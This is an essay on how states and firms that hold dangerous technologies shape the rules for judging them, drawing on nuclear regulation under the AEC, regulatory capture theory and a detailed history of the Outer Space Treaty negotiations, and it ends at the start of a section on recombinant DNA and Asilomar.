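# When the holders of a dangerous technology write the rules for judging it

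## Why the holders of a technology end up writing its rules

In January 1956 a group of electric utilities led by Detroit Edison asked the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for a permit to build a nuclear reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The design was a fast breeder, far more complicated than the reactors engineers knew best. The commission's panel of outside experts warned in an internal report that too little was known to say the reactor could run there "without public hazard", but the commission granted the permit. At the time the AEC ran the country's nuclear weapons program, had orders from Congress to encourage private nuclear power, and wrote the safety rules for it. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, calls these jobs "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

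Wherever only a few actors understand a technology well, the people who build it also supply the facts about it, and they often draft the norms everyone else uses to judge it. This has happened with spacecraft, genetic engineering and nuclear weapons, and it is happening now with the most capable AI systems.

A possessor is a state or company that has the technology and controls access to it. A non-possessor is a state, group or public that lacks the technology but bears its risks, as the people of Detroit and Toledo did. The expertise gap is the difference between what possessors and non-possessors can know about how the technology works and fails. It depends more on access than on talent. A country with first-rate physicists may still know less than a possessor if none of them has ever worked on a reactor.

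### Where the gap comes from

Secrecy is the simplest cause. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US government held a virtual monopoly on atomic technology and kept the data to itself. The restrictions shut out American companies as well as foreign governments. In 1953, industry spokesmen told Congress that they could make no progress until it loosened the restrictions, which it did in 1954. When the law creates a gap in knowledge, legislators can close it by changing the law.

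The cost of experiments is harder to remove by law. In the mid-1950s nobody was sure how radiation would change the materials inside a reactor, how well steel would withstand the stress, or how water would react with uranium. Finding out required running reactors, and the AEC had them. Anyone who didn't had to rely on what the AEC told them, including about how much it did not know. The expert panel's doubts about the Lake Erie reactor were in an internal document, so the AEC's ignorance was hidden from outsiders along with its knowledge.

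Some know-how comes only from building the technology. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) draw on the historical record and designers' recollections to conclude that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words, equations or diagrams. They argue that if design stopped and the designers trained no successors, the world would, in an important though qualified sense, have uninvented the bomb. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes a similar case with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Although physicists had published papers on it, only people who had already built one could build another somewhere else.

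So publishing the documents will not close the gap completely, but judging a rule about warheads takes far less knowledge than building a warhead. A foreign scientist, for example, can measure radioactive fallout without being able to design the bomb that caused it. Possessors also have an interest in overstating how much of their know-how a good rule needs.

### How norms are made

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a state that dislikes the text can stay out. States that have a dangerous technology therefore have leverage over the terms of any treaty on it, because the treaty would be much less useful without them.

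Customary international law forms without anyone having to sign it. A rule arises when states generally act in a certain way and believe that the law requires or permits it. Lawyers call that belief *opinio juris*. The International Law Commission, a UN body that works on codifying international law, explains in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) that both the practice and the belief are required. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but this is only a habit because none of them thinks the law compels it. The commission calls belief without practice "mere aspiration". Once a customary rule exists, it binds all states except any that have persistently objected to it.

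When only a few states have a technology, nearly all the practice is theirs, which seems to let them write the rules. The commission's test limits this somewhat. The practice has to be widespread and representative, and it has to include the "specially affected" states, a term the commission says has nothing to do with power. Silence can count as acceptance, but only if the silent state knew about the practice, had the time and ability to respond, and was in a situation that called for a response. For example, a government that could not have known what another state's satellites were doing has not accepted it by staying silent. The conduct of companies does not count as practice, though it may help in assessing what states do.

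A treaty can also write down an existing custom, firm up an emerging one, or start a new practice that states come to accept as law. In the last case, a text that a handful of governments drafted can bind countries that never joined it.

Under consensus, a treaty, declaration or standard passes without a vote if the chair asks for objections and nobody formally objects. In principle any participant can block the text, but to do so a delegation has to be in the room, have read the draft, and be willing to take the blame for stopping everyone else. Delegations that were absent or afraid to object may therefore be counted as agreeing.

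A technical standard specifies how to make, measure or test something. Engineers write most standards in committees, and they often work for the firms that will use the standards. Following a standard is usually voluntary until a law, a regulator or a large customer requires it. Rules that an industry wrote for itself can then acquire something close to legal force.

Legislators seldom have much technical knowledge, so they tend to state a goal and leave the details to an agency. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to protect public health and safety from radiation and gave it wide discretion about how. The commission's staff then wrote the rules that mattered to reactor builders.

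### Where possessors get their hold

Some of the most effective ways to shape a norm are used before anyone debates its content. One is deciding who gets a seat. If the criterion is technical competence, the technology's holders meet it automatically and most others do not. Another is deciding when and where to meet. A delegation of one may have to miss a session called at two weeks' notice in an expensive city, which would only inconvenience a delegation of thirty.

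The next step is to sort questions into technical and political ones. In 1956 C. Rogers McCullough, the chairman of the AEC's expert panel, told Congress that deciding whether a reactor's hazard was "acceptably low" was "a matter of competent judgment". That phrase combines two questions. Engineers are qualified to judge how likely a serious accident is and how bad it would be, but they have no special authority on how much of that risk the people along Lake Erie should bear, or for whose benefit. Once both questions count as technical, the public has no standing to discuss either.

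Whoever writes the first draft has a less obvious advantage, because everyone else must propose amendments and find support for each one, and whatever the draft leaves out may never be discussed. Omissions from the official record also matter. Lawyers use statements in multilateral debates as evidence of opinio juris, so an objection left out of the minutes may later look like assent.

The AEC also decided what its safety standard meant. To get a construction permit, a utility had to give "reasonable assurance" that its plant would run "without undue risk" to the public, and the AEC determined what counted as "reasonable" and "undue". The applicant supplied the facts, submitting its own safety analysis, site description and operating plan for the staff to review. At the construction stage, the AEC did not ask for final safety data.

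The AEC could not write universal standards because reactor designs were so new and varied. Although its officials knew that building first and settling safety questions later was open to dispute, they saw no other way to develop nuclear power quickly. But the speed was a policy choice that came from the promotional half of the agency's mandate.

### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators shift toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. The idea comes mostly from the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase there. Stigler rejected the usual assumption that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. "As a rule," he wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry", which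 benefits from it.

Stigler's reasoning starts from the government's power to compel people, which no company has. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, hinder substitutes for its product, fix prices, or keep out newcomers. He thought control of entry was especially attractive, because without it new firms would soon arrive to share any cash subsidy. By his account, the US airline regulator had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

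Voters tolerate this because each of them loses so little. Stigler put the cost of American oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more. Spread over some 200 million people, that is about $25 each, too little to make anyone study the quota system, while the refiners had a strong reason to learn it in detail.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. The limits were looser where many farmers owned trucks, where rail hauls were long enough that trucks posed little threat, and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for about half the variation between states for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the link with road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance. The results are decent evidence that organized interests shape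 rules, but they fall well short of showing that industries generally acquire their regulation. A largely admiring reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later began with the complaint that he "overclaims".

The AEC fits his model badly. The utilities were wary of nuclear power, which offered no quick profits, and the government coaxed them in with free research and a seven-year waiver of fuel charges. The pressure to go easy on safety came largely from inside the agency and from a Congress worried about falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. A regulator that wants a technology to succeed may be lenient even if the industry hasn't captured it.

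More recent writers use a broader definition. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, counts a policy outcome as capture only if it is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Both weak rules and strict rules that shut out competitors can qualify, and most of the AI policy experts interviewed for the paper feared weak rules. On this definition, a company's involvement in policymaking does not by itself prove capture. But applying the definition requires deciding what the public interest is, and people disagree about that at least as much as about the rules.

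Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes a narrower mechanism that matters a great deal for complicated technologies. When American agencies draft a rule, they must consider everything outsiders submit, and the law does not require those submissions to be brief. A well-funded company can prevail without winning the argument by sending in so many studies, memoranda, objections and petitions that public-interest groups, which have to read them all to reply, run out of money and drop out. Wagner calls this information capture. It can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when nobody is trying to manipulate anything.

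Wagner was writing mainly about pollution and toxic chemicals, but the lesson applies to other technologies. Secrecy keeps outsiders ignorant, and unlimited, unsorted disclosure can leave them nearly as badly off.

### Expert networks

People who are not defending an industry can also influence the rules. Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, defines an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals who are recognized as experts on a subject and claim authority over the knowledge needed to make policy on it. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, standards for deciding which claims are sound, and a policy project.

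Haas argues that specialists gain influence when governments are uncertain. A government facing something like a threat to the ozone layer may not know what its own interests are. It turns to specialists, who explain the problem and in doing so suggest what the government should want. If the specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their outlook becomes the normal way of seeing the subject, and the positions of governments that listen to the same network start to converge.

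International networks of scientists offer non-possessors some hope, because they can give a small state advice it could not produce itself. Haas counted control over knowledge as a form of power, but he also found that how far states follow experts depends strongly on how power is distributed among those states. A network may also be based inside a possessor state. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traced the shared international understanding of nuclear arms control in large part to an American epistemic community. Experts may sincerely want to restrain a technology and still share their own government's view of it.

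### The case for letting possessors lead

The holders of a technology can seriously argue that they should write its rules because they know what is feasible, and this argument does not depend on anyone's good character. Someone who has never run a reactor may demand a safeguard that cannot work, or one that operators can satisfy on paper without making anything safer. A rule written too early may also freeze a design that engineers would soon have improved on, which was a real danger in the 1950s, when no reactor type had yet proved best.

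The holders of a technology also have to obey its rules. A modest rule that every holder follows may prevent more harm than a strict one they all ignore, and between states there is usually nobody to enforce a rule. Outsiders may also regulate the hazard that makes headlines while a duller and more dangerous one gets no attention. Such mistakes also hurt those without the technology, who lose whatever good it would have done them. In 1955 Willard Libby, a commissioner of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), worried that "unnecessary regulation" would end nuclear power before it got started. Holders care about safety too. The AEC and the industry both understood that one bad accident could set nuclear power back by years. Even Wei and colleagues, who set out to study regulatory capture, call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable".

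Possessors' technical knowledge, their power to disobey, and their fear of accidents are good reasons to consult them throughout, but weaker reasons to let them write the rules. Knowing what is feasible qualifies someone to say what a safeguard would cost and whether it would work, but it doesn't settle how much risk other people should accept. The argument that possessors are more likely to obey rules they write is partly circular, because they decide whether to obey, and a threat to ignore a rule is a bargaining move as well as a prediction. Their fear of accidents also competes with their fear of losing a race. In 1953 one AEC commissioner was already speaking of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union.

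Walker judges that the priority the AEC gave to weapons and promotion gradually damaged its credibility as a regulator and undermined public confidence in its safety program. In October 1974, President Ford signed a law that split the AEC into two new agencies, one to regulate nuclear power and the other to develop energy technology (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

One agency's history cannot settle whether possessors should lead, and the general arguments on both sides rest on claims about what happens when they do or don't. Those claims can be checked against particular cases by asking five questions:

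1. Who held the expertise? It may have sat with a government, a company or a profession, and some of it may have been within reach of outsiders who looked for it.
2. Who drafted? The names on the final text are a poor guide, since the first draft often comes from somewhere else.
3. What did non-possessors try? They can build up expertise of their own, call a different meeting, go to court, or refuse to sign.
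4. What did they win? A seat at the table and a changed clause are different prizes.
5. Did the rule hold? Obedience that costs nothing tells us little. The United Nations commentary on custom treats a state's practice as better evidence of law when it runs against that state's clear interests, and the same test suits a company.

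## The Outer Space Treaty, 1957–1967

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is still the basic law of space. It lets every state explore and use space and the Moon, forbids national claims to territory there, and bans nuclear weapons from orbit. Diplomats wrote it in the decade after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. For most of that decade, only the Soviet Union and the United States could launch anything into orbit. Every other country was exposed to falling debris, the effects of high-altitude nuclear tests, and satellite cameras it could not detect.

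Space lawyers tend to remember the drafting as unusually fair. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which drafted the treaty, was the first permanent UN body to formally adopt decision-making by consensus, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty unanimously. In *The exclusive making of space law*, the legal scholar Cris van Eijk (2025) calls this view a "myth of inclusivity". Van Eijk argues from digitized records that the United States and the Soviet Union controlled who joined the committee, who could attend, how silence counted and who saw the drafts. The records come from 18 UN, American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian archives. None of the archives belongs to an African member of the committee, and none is Soviet, so the evidence about Soviet motives comes mostly from Western cables.

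### Choosing the members

The United States would have preferred to keep space off the international agenda. In 1956, lawyers at the UN's civil aviation agency suggested that it might one day regulate space. Washington feared for its spy satellite program and persuaded the agency's president to drop the subject. The same year, India tried to put Antarctica before the General Assembly. Western governments talked India out of it, but the attempt pushed them into negotiating an Antarctic treaty. American officials concluded that managing such a discussion was easier than preventing it.

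A small UN committee suited American officials because it kept out Communist China, which was not a UN member, and made American plans look international. In 1961 Richard Gardner of the State Department told a British colleague that the US wanted to exploit space mainly with other Western powers, but to "legitimize it by bringing it under the UN umbrella".

The General Assembly set up a temporary committee of 18 states in December 1958, after four months of bargaining between Washington, Moscow and their close allies. American, British, Canadian and Australian officials said the members had been picked for scientific capacity, which they sometimes defined as having taken part in the International Geophysical Year, a joint research program of 1957–58. About 80 percent of UN members had taken part, so that test could not have narrowed the field to 18. Canada had wanted a committee of nine,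 with automatic seats for the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada and Australia, and one seat each for Latin America, Asia and Eastern Europe.

The main dispute was over the balance between the blocs. The Soviet Union, as the first country in space, refused to join a committee that could outvote it. The US proposed its NATO and Commonwealth allies as members, the Soviet Union proposed Czechoslovakia, Poland and Egypt, and the US let the Latin American states choose three members among themselves. Nobody consulted the countries of Asia, Africa or Oceania. A month before the vote, India, Pakistan and Ghana did not know that negotiations were under way. The Soviet bloc boycotted the committee until 1962 because it disliked the result, and India and Egypt stayed away to avoid looking partisan.

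The committee became permanent in 1959 with 24 members. This time each superpower also checked how a candidate had voted on whether Beijing or Taiwan should hold China's UN seat, and rejected those that had voted against its position. By 1961 dozens of new African states had joined the UN, and a committee without any of them was becoming hard to defend. Britain and the United States were still reluctant to add them, and a British official told his delegation to "get rid of the 'African addition' point at once". NASA ran three tracking stations in apartheid South Africa, and American officials did not want an open debate about membership that might draw attention to them.

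The new members were chosen in a rush. France consulted the French-speaking African states, which reportedly picked Chad. Nigeria was eager to join and at first had the support of both superpowers, but Moscow vetoed it less than 36 hours before the vote, and someone wrote Sierra Leone over its name on the printed resolutions. Britain asked Ghana only hours before the vote. Ghana declined, and Morocco took the place. Mongolia, a Soviet ally, also joined, bringing the committee to 28 members, where it stayed until 1974.

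Van Eijk reads scientific capacity as a stand-in for whiteness. The private cables give this some support, and the two superpowers never proposed a majority-Black state for the committee in 1958 or 1959. But in 1959 they also struck Ireland and Finland from the list to keep the committee small, so Cold War calculations about seats explain some of the exclusions without reference to race.

### Who was in the room

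Membership of the committee was of little use to a state that could not send delegates to its meetings. Between 1959 and the end of 1966 the committee and its legal subcommittee met 186 times by van Eijk's count, although the figures in the footnote, which include the scientific subcommittee, add up to 180. About half the meetings were in New York and half in Geneva. Washington and Moscow largely set the schedule, so it depended on how well they were getting along. From 1959 to 1962 the committee broke the General Assembly's rules in scheduling 72 percent of its meetings.

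As was typical, the United States and the Soviet Union arranged the session that produced most of the treaty between themselves. On 17 June 1966 they agreed to convene the legal subcommittee in Geneva on 12 July, which gave Washington the date it wanted and Moscow the place. Later that summer they had the committee's chairman, Kurt Waldheim of Austria, replace a planned meeting with a different one at less than two weeks' notice. This was an annoyance for large foreign ministries, but smaller ones had to pay for last-minute flights, pull someone out of an embassy, or miss the session.

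Chad spoke only twice in the whole decade. Its ambassador in Washington, Adam Malick Sow, also represented the country in one of the General Assembly's main committees, in COPUOS and in both COPUOS subcommittees. In June 1962 he was Chad's only delegate at a Geneva meeting attended by many astrophysicists, and he left two weeks early to prepare for the General Assembly.

New York was no easier, because diplomats also faced segregation in the United States. In 1961 only 5 percent of the rentals available in Washington were open to Black diplomats, and landlords who accepted them often charged extra. That March a Maryland restaurant refused to serve Sierra Leone's chargé d'affaires, William Fitzjohn, and President Kennedy's apology arrived on the country's first independence day. In June another restaurant on the same road turned Sow away as he drove to present his credentials at the White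 House. African delegations in New York depended on the US mission to the UN for help with housing, schools and safety while it lobbied them for their votes.

Van Eijk does not claim that American officials knowingly exploited this dependence. It is also uncertain how far it explains the delegations' silence. Sierra Leone's ambassador complained in 1963 of "difficulties of personnel" whether the committee met in New York or Geneva, but van Eijk inferred the link to segregation. Sierra Leone spoke often in 1962 and 1963 but then participated less, missing nearly all the legal subcommittee's meetings in 1964, 5 of 16 in 1965 and half in 1966. Over roughly the same period its embassy grew from three full-time employees to six, so a shortage of staff cannot fully explain the change. Space may have mattered less to a new government than other business. An American delegate reported in 1963 that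 the smaller countries showed little "real demonstrated interest", though countries given three weeks' notice of a meeting may have seemed uninterested for other reasons.

The sources disagree about who attended the legal subcommittee in the summer of 1966. Dembling and Arons (1967), in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, state that all 28 members were present. Both were NASA lawyers, and Dembling (1997) says he was a member of the US delegation. A British report from that August says Chad and Morocco attended only occasionally and took no part, and that Sierra Leone was "not represented throughout the meeting", which could mean never or not always. A second British report, dated a day later, lists only Albania and Chad as absent. Van Eijk concludes that Chad did not attend at all that year, but the first report says it attended occasionally.

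The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Sixty-Eighth Meeting* (1966) lists 24 delegations on 26 July, without Albania, Chad, Morocco or Sierra Leone. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting* (1966) lists 22 on 4 August, when the delegates summed up what they had agreed. No delegate from Africa south of the Sahara attended on either day. Dembling and Arons may have meant only that every member sent a delegate at some point.

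### Silence as agreement

Absences mattered because the committee worked by consensus. Its chairman would announce a decision "unless I hear any objection", and an absent state could not object. For those present, objecting meant forcing a vote and perhaps wrecking a fragile truce between the superpowers, on whom many members relied for aid or trade.

The space powers also influenced which issues other states had the chance to object to. In 1962 the State Department told its delegates to put the scientific subcommittee's report first on the agenda and to spend as long as possible on it, so that little time would remain for legal questions. Technical debate favored states that could send experts and left the others relying on briefings from the space powers and their allies. Sow relied on such briefings to follow the meetings he attended.

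Delegates who spoke up could still find their words missing from the committee's reports, which were the General Assembly's main source on its work. In 1959 the Americans arrived at the temporary committee with a report already written. A working group of five friendly states approved it in 12 days, 13 states then accepted it, and it went to the General Assembly as the committee's unanimous view. In June 1962 the Indian delegate, Krishna Rao, proposed a list of conclusions for the legal subcommittee's report. American delegates later told Congress that the subcommittee had not actively considered it, probably because Rao left Geneva the next day. In 1964 Rao complained that the draft report omitted his proposal to reserve space for peaceful purposes. The committee approved that year's report before it was available in French or Spanish, over the objections of France and Mexico.

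Some records of the negotiations were lost because the UN secretariat was overworked. On 8 December 1966 Liberia's president, William Tubman, asked the General Assembly to halt all space experiments for perhaps five years, except those that states had approved in advance by international agreement. He said that small countries shared the same heavens as the great powers and would share their catastrophes. He did not know that the treaty was already finished. The UN's record of the speech is lost, but the text survives because Liberia's mission sent in a copy, which UNOOSA, the UN's space office, now lists among the negotiating documents.

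### Secret texts and an unsubmitted one

The treaty began as the Declaration of Legal Principles, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1963. The declaration was not binding, but many lawyers took it as a statement of existing customary law. The US and the Soviet Union wrote it in six months of secret talks and agreed to oppose amendments from any "publicity-seeking neutral". The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, then told the General Assembly's political committee that the text had come from public debate and "not by secret agreement reached behind closed doors".

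The closest allies learned of such talks first. In June 1966, as negotiations on the treaty began, the American mission gave Britain, Canada and Australia a frank account, and planned a "less candid but fairly complete briefing" for a larger group of friendly states. By the time the larger group saw a text, it was hard to change because any amendment needed the support of most of the committee. India, Chad, Sierra Leone and Morocco, which belonged to neither bloc's circle, saw drafts only when the committee received them, and only if they attended.

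The treaty was negotiated more openly than the 1963 declaration, which the United States and the Soviet Union had written in private. In June 1966 the two powers submitted rival drafts, and that summer delegates in Geneva debated both article by article, in meetings whose minutes are now public. The drafts differed on substantive questions, including how much of space the treaty should cover and whether states had to report what they did there. Still, most of the agreed text came from the Soviet draft, which largely repeated the 1963 declaration. The delegate of Bulgaria, a Soviet ally, remarked that the space powers had "a preponderant role" in preparing the treaty as well as in space.

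Krishna Rao protested on 13 July that the session had opened at very short notice, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1966). He told the subcommittee that agreement between the Americans and the Soviets did not oblige anyone else to share their opinion, and that a third text might well emerge. According to an American cable that Van Eijk found, dated six days later, Rao had in mind a complete draft treaty that he had written and brought to the meeting. The Lebanese delegate, Chammas, talked him out of submitting it, fearing that it would upset the two powers' cooperation. The draft has never surfaced, so nobody knows how much it differed from theirs.

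After the session ended, the remaining disputes returned to private talks. In October the Soviet negotiator, Platon Morozov, asked his American counterpart, Arthur Goldberg, to keep the extent of their agreement confidential, and Goldberg accepted. The White House announced the treaty on 8 December and leaked the text, which *The New York Times* printed the next morning. The UN secretariat received a copy four days after that, and the General Assembly's political committee received one on 15 December. The full assembly endorsed the treaty on 19 December. Delegations whose capitals were many time zones away had a few days, at the end of a long session, to form a view of it.

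### What the non-possessors won

They won more than the procedure suggests. The Soviet draft's preamble said that space exploration should benefit all countries "irrespective of their degree of economic or scientific development", but a preamble states aims and creates no duties of its own. Delegates from India, Brazil, Egypt, Czechoslovakia and Hungary argued that the words belonged in the binding text. A Soviet redraft of Article I dated 29 July still lacked them, but the final Article I includes them.

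Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, had asked for more. Its wording, recorded in the United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966), would have had the space powers give other states facilities and opportunities to take part in space activities and gain practical benefits from them. The committee never agreed to that. Brazil's delegate welcomed the phrase about development but said it was not enough without a duty to share information. He compared space with atomic energy, where all nations shared the risks but very few enjoyed the benefits.

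In December 1966 Goldberg told the General Assembly's political committee that Article I, along with other provisions, was "a strong safeguard for the interests of those states" with little or no space program. At US Senate hearings a few months later, J. William Fulbright and Albert Gore asked him whether the article would oblige the US to open its communications satellites, even military ones, to every country. Goldberg replied that the article set out general goals, and that sharing any particular satellite would take a separate agreement. The Foreign Relations Committee then recorded its understanding that the first paragraph of Article I left the US free to decide "how it shares the benefits and results of its space activities".

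Goldberg's two statements do not quite contradict each other, since in December he was talking mainly about open access and in the spring about sharing benefits. The committee's reading does not bind other countries, but it shows how the state with the most benefits to share understood its duty to share them. The non-possessors had moved their phrase into the binding text without getting anyone to say what it required.

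The non-possessors did better on scope. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. India, Austria, Japan, France and Mexico backed the Soviet version, partly because many of the rules would have been unworkable if they applied only on the Moon, and the Americans gave way. Without that change, the treaty would have had few rules for orbit, where nearly all space activity has taken place. The non-possessors got their way because the superpowers disagreed and they could support one side.

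States that hosted tracking stations had bargaining power. The Soviet Union wanted any country that let one space power track satellites from its territory to offer every other space power the same terms. The demand was aimed mainly at the United States, which had many such stations abroad while the Soviet Union had few, but the burden would have fallen on the hosts. Mexico's delegate observed that the text specified the duties of countries like his but not those of the space powers. Australia, Brazil, Japan and others also opposed the demand, and it nearly prevented agreement on the treaty. Under the final Article X, a host only has to "consider on a basis of equality" another state's request to observe the flight of its own space objects, and any arrangement needs the host's consent.

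### What they lost

India's main demand was that the treaty reserve all of space for peaceful purposes, which Austria, Japan, Brazil, Mexico and Iran also wanted. Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, celestial bodies and the rest of space. But it reserves only the Moon and other celestial bodies for exclusively peaceful use, and prohibits bases, weapons tests and military maneuvers there. Rao warned that because this rule left out the rest of space, the treaty might be read as "legal licence for the use of outer space for non-peaceful purposes".

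Dembling and Arons explained the gap the following year. Both powers were well known to have launched military satellites already, they wrote, and considering a ban on them would have raised controversial issues that the disarmament negotiations were already handling. Japan had accepted the narrower rule from the start to get a treaty quickly. The omission mattered more as the technology developed. A book from IDSA (2025), a defense research institute in New Delhi, criticizes the treaty for not settling whether states may fire ballistic missiles through space, use conventional weapons there, or build weapons to destroy satellites.

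The superpowers also resisted strict rules on contamination. In the early 1960s the US had exploded nuclear weapons at high altitude and, in Project West Ford, released a vast cloud of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. India wanted binding rules requiring states to take every precaution against polluting the Earth or other celestial bodies. In 1963 the superpowers cut the environmental language out of the declaration, and India noticed only afterward. In 1966 Washington advised its delegation to accept the Soviet sentence on contamination, reasoning that it would reassure the non-aligned states and help both powers avoid "less flexible institutional arrangements on contamination".

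Article IX requires states to avoid harmful contamination when exploring space, and to consult before any experiment that they have reason to believe could interfere harmfully with other states' activities. But the state planning the experiment decides whether it has reason to believe so. Japan proposed that this state should also notify the UN secretary-general in advance. Morozov refused, because his government wanted the secretary-general to have no part in applying the treaty. Another Japanese amendment would have required maximum care for the natural resources and environment of celestial bodies. Japan's delegate withdrew it too, saying he suspected that the space powers feared it would restrict them.

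India's third defeat was temporary. Rao wanted launching states to be "absolutely" liable for the damage they caused, meaning that victims would not have to prove fault. The possessors put off the question, and the treaty says "internationally" liable, a term nobody defined. But the General Assembly asked the committee to keep working on a separate liability convention, and the convention the Assembly adopted in 1971 makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage on the ground.

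### Whether consensus protected anyone

Defenders of the process see consensus as protection for small states. Nandasiri Jasentuliyana, whom van Eijk describes as a former chair of COPUOS, credited it with enabling small and developing countries to help shape space law. Lyall and Larsen argue in their textbook *Space Law* that the rule constrains both sides, because neither the space powers nor the other states can get what they want without the other group's consent. Eilene Galloway, a researcher for the US Congress, recalled that when the two superpowers finally agreed on something, the Indian delegate would get up and disagree, and then "we had to attend to his concerns, whatever they were".

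Galloway's memory fits the minutes of 1966, in which Rao objects at length and other delegates answer him. But answering an objection can mean just finding wording that quiets it, as the American advice on contamination shows. In principle India could have blocked the whole treaty by refusing to agree, but neither it nor any other country outside the two blocs ever did. A veto is most useful to a state that can do without the agreement. The US and the Soviet Union could go on launching rockets without a treaty, whereas the countries beneath those rockets needed some law. American officials understood this. In 1973 the US mission to the UN reported that the US had far more influence over the space committee's enlargement in the committee itself than in the General Assembly, because the committee decided only by consensus.

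The obvious alternative was a majority vote in the General Assembly, where states without the technology outnumbered those with it. They might well have passed a ban on all military uses of space, which the two states with military satellites would have had no reason to sign.

The best argument for the process as it was is that a narrow treaty the space powers obeyed was worth more than a broad one they would have ignored, and the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit was valuable to everybody. Karl-Heinz Böckstiegel, a prominent space lawyer, has suggested that the treaty succeeded because early delegates seemed less aware of the interests at stake. COPUOS produced many more binding treaties before it enlarged than after. But as van Eijk points out, Böckstiegel's explanation implies that the interests were there all along and that somebody benefited because they weren't discussed.

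The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit owed little to wider consensus. The General Assembly called for it by acclamation in October 1963, but only after the United States and the Soviet Union had come to want it. The two powers also interpreted the ban. Less than a month after the treaty entered into force on 10 October 1967, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was apparently developing a system to launch nuclear warheads into space and bring them down before they completed an orbit. He said this would not violate the treaty, because the weapons would not be in full orbit. The Soviet Union later deployed the system. No state is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit since, but in 2024 the US accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied it, and vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed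 the ban.

More than 110 states have joined the treaty, which its defenders cite as proof that the world accepts it. The number is decent evidence that governments preferred the treaty to nothing. It is weaker evidence that they thought the terms fair, because a country without rockets gives up almost nothing by promising not to put a bomb in orbit and would have gained nothing by staying out.

### The Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords

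COPUOS began to admit more developing countries in 1974, and in 1979 the enlarged committee completed the Moon Agreement, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus that December. The agreement calls the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. It requires its parties to set up an international regime to govern mining once mining is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries. These terms were much closer to what Egypt and Brazil had wanted in 1966.

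Few states joined the 1979 Moon Agreement. The US, the Soviet Union and China stayed out, France and India signed but never ratified, and 17 parties remained after Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024. The space powers had let the text through the committee and then declined to be bound by it, as treaty law allows. The limits of the 1967 treaty therefore cannot all be blamed on which states took part in drafting it. Wider participation would have improved the draft, but it would not have obliged the US and the Soviet Union to ratify it.

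Enlarging COPUOS did not bring full participation either. Van Eijk calculates that from 2009 to 2022 an average of 19 percent of members were absent each year and another 27 percent attended without speaking. Chad and Sierra Leone are still often absent.

Since 2020 the US has bypassed the committee with the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon. NASA and the State Department drafted them, and eight governments signed first, including those of Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan. Governments that join later sign the same text. The accords are political commitments without legal force. They affirm the 1967 treaty, provide for "safety zones" around operations on the Moon, and state that extracting space resources is not inherently national appropriation, which Article II of the treaty forbids. By the start of 2026 more than fifty states had signed, including India but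 not Russia or China. If states begin mining on these terms and others treat it as lawful, the accords' reading of Article II could become customary law, although few countries have the means to take part.

The records of 1966 contain support for both sides of that dispute. According to Dembling and Arons, most delegations seemed to agree with the French delegate that the "use" of space meant exploitation, and he mentioned extracting minerals from the Moon as one possible use. On 4 August, however, Belgium's delegate noted that several delegations had read the ban on appropriation as covering private property as well as sovereignty, and that apparently nobody had contradicted them.

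## Recombinant DNA: the Asilomar conference and the Cambridge citizens' board, 1974–1977

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By the early 1970s biologists could use enzymes to cut DNA at specific points. They could then attach a piece to a carrier, or vector, such as a virus or a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put it into a bacterium, which copied the foreign gene every time it divided. University scientists, rather than governments, were the first to have this technique, and they raised the alarm about it themselves.

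Researchers usually used a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard of the plan from Berg's student and telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Pollack later said such research was in a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

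Scientists feared that an engineered bacterium might escape, infect people and carry a gene for a toxin, drug resistance or cancer. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's warning that accidents in this field "are self-replicating and could also be contagious". In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee under Berg published a letter asking researchers to put off certain experiments and calling for an international meeting. Researchers complied, although no law required them to.

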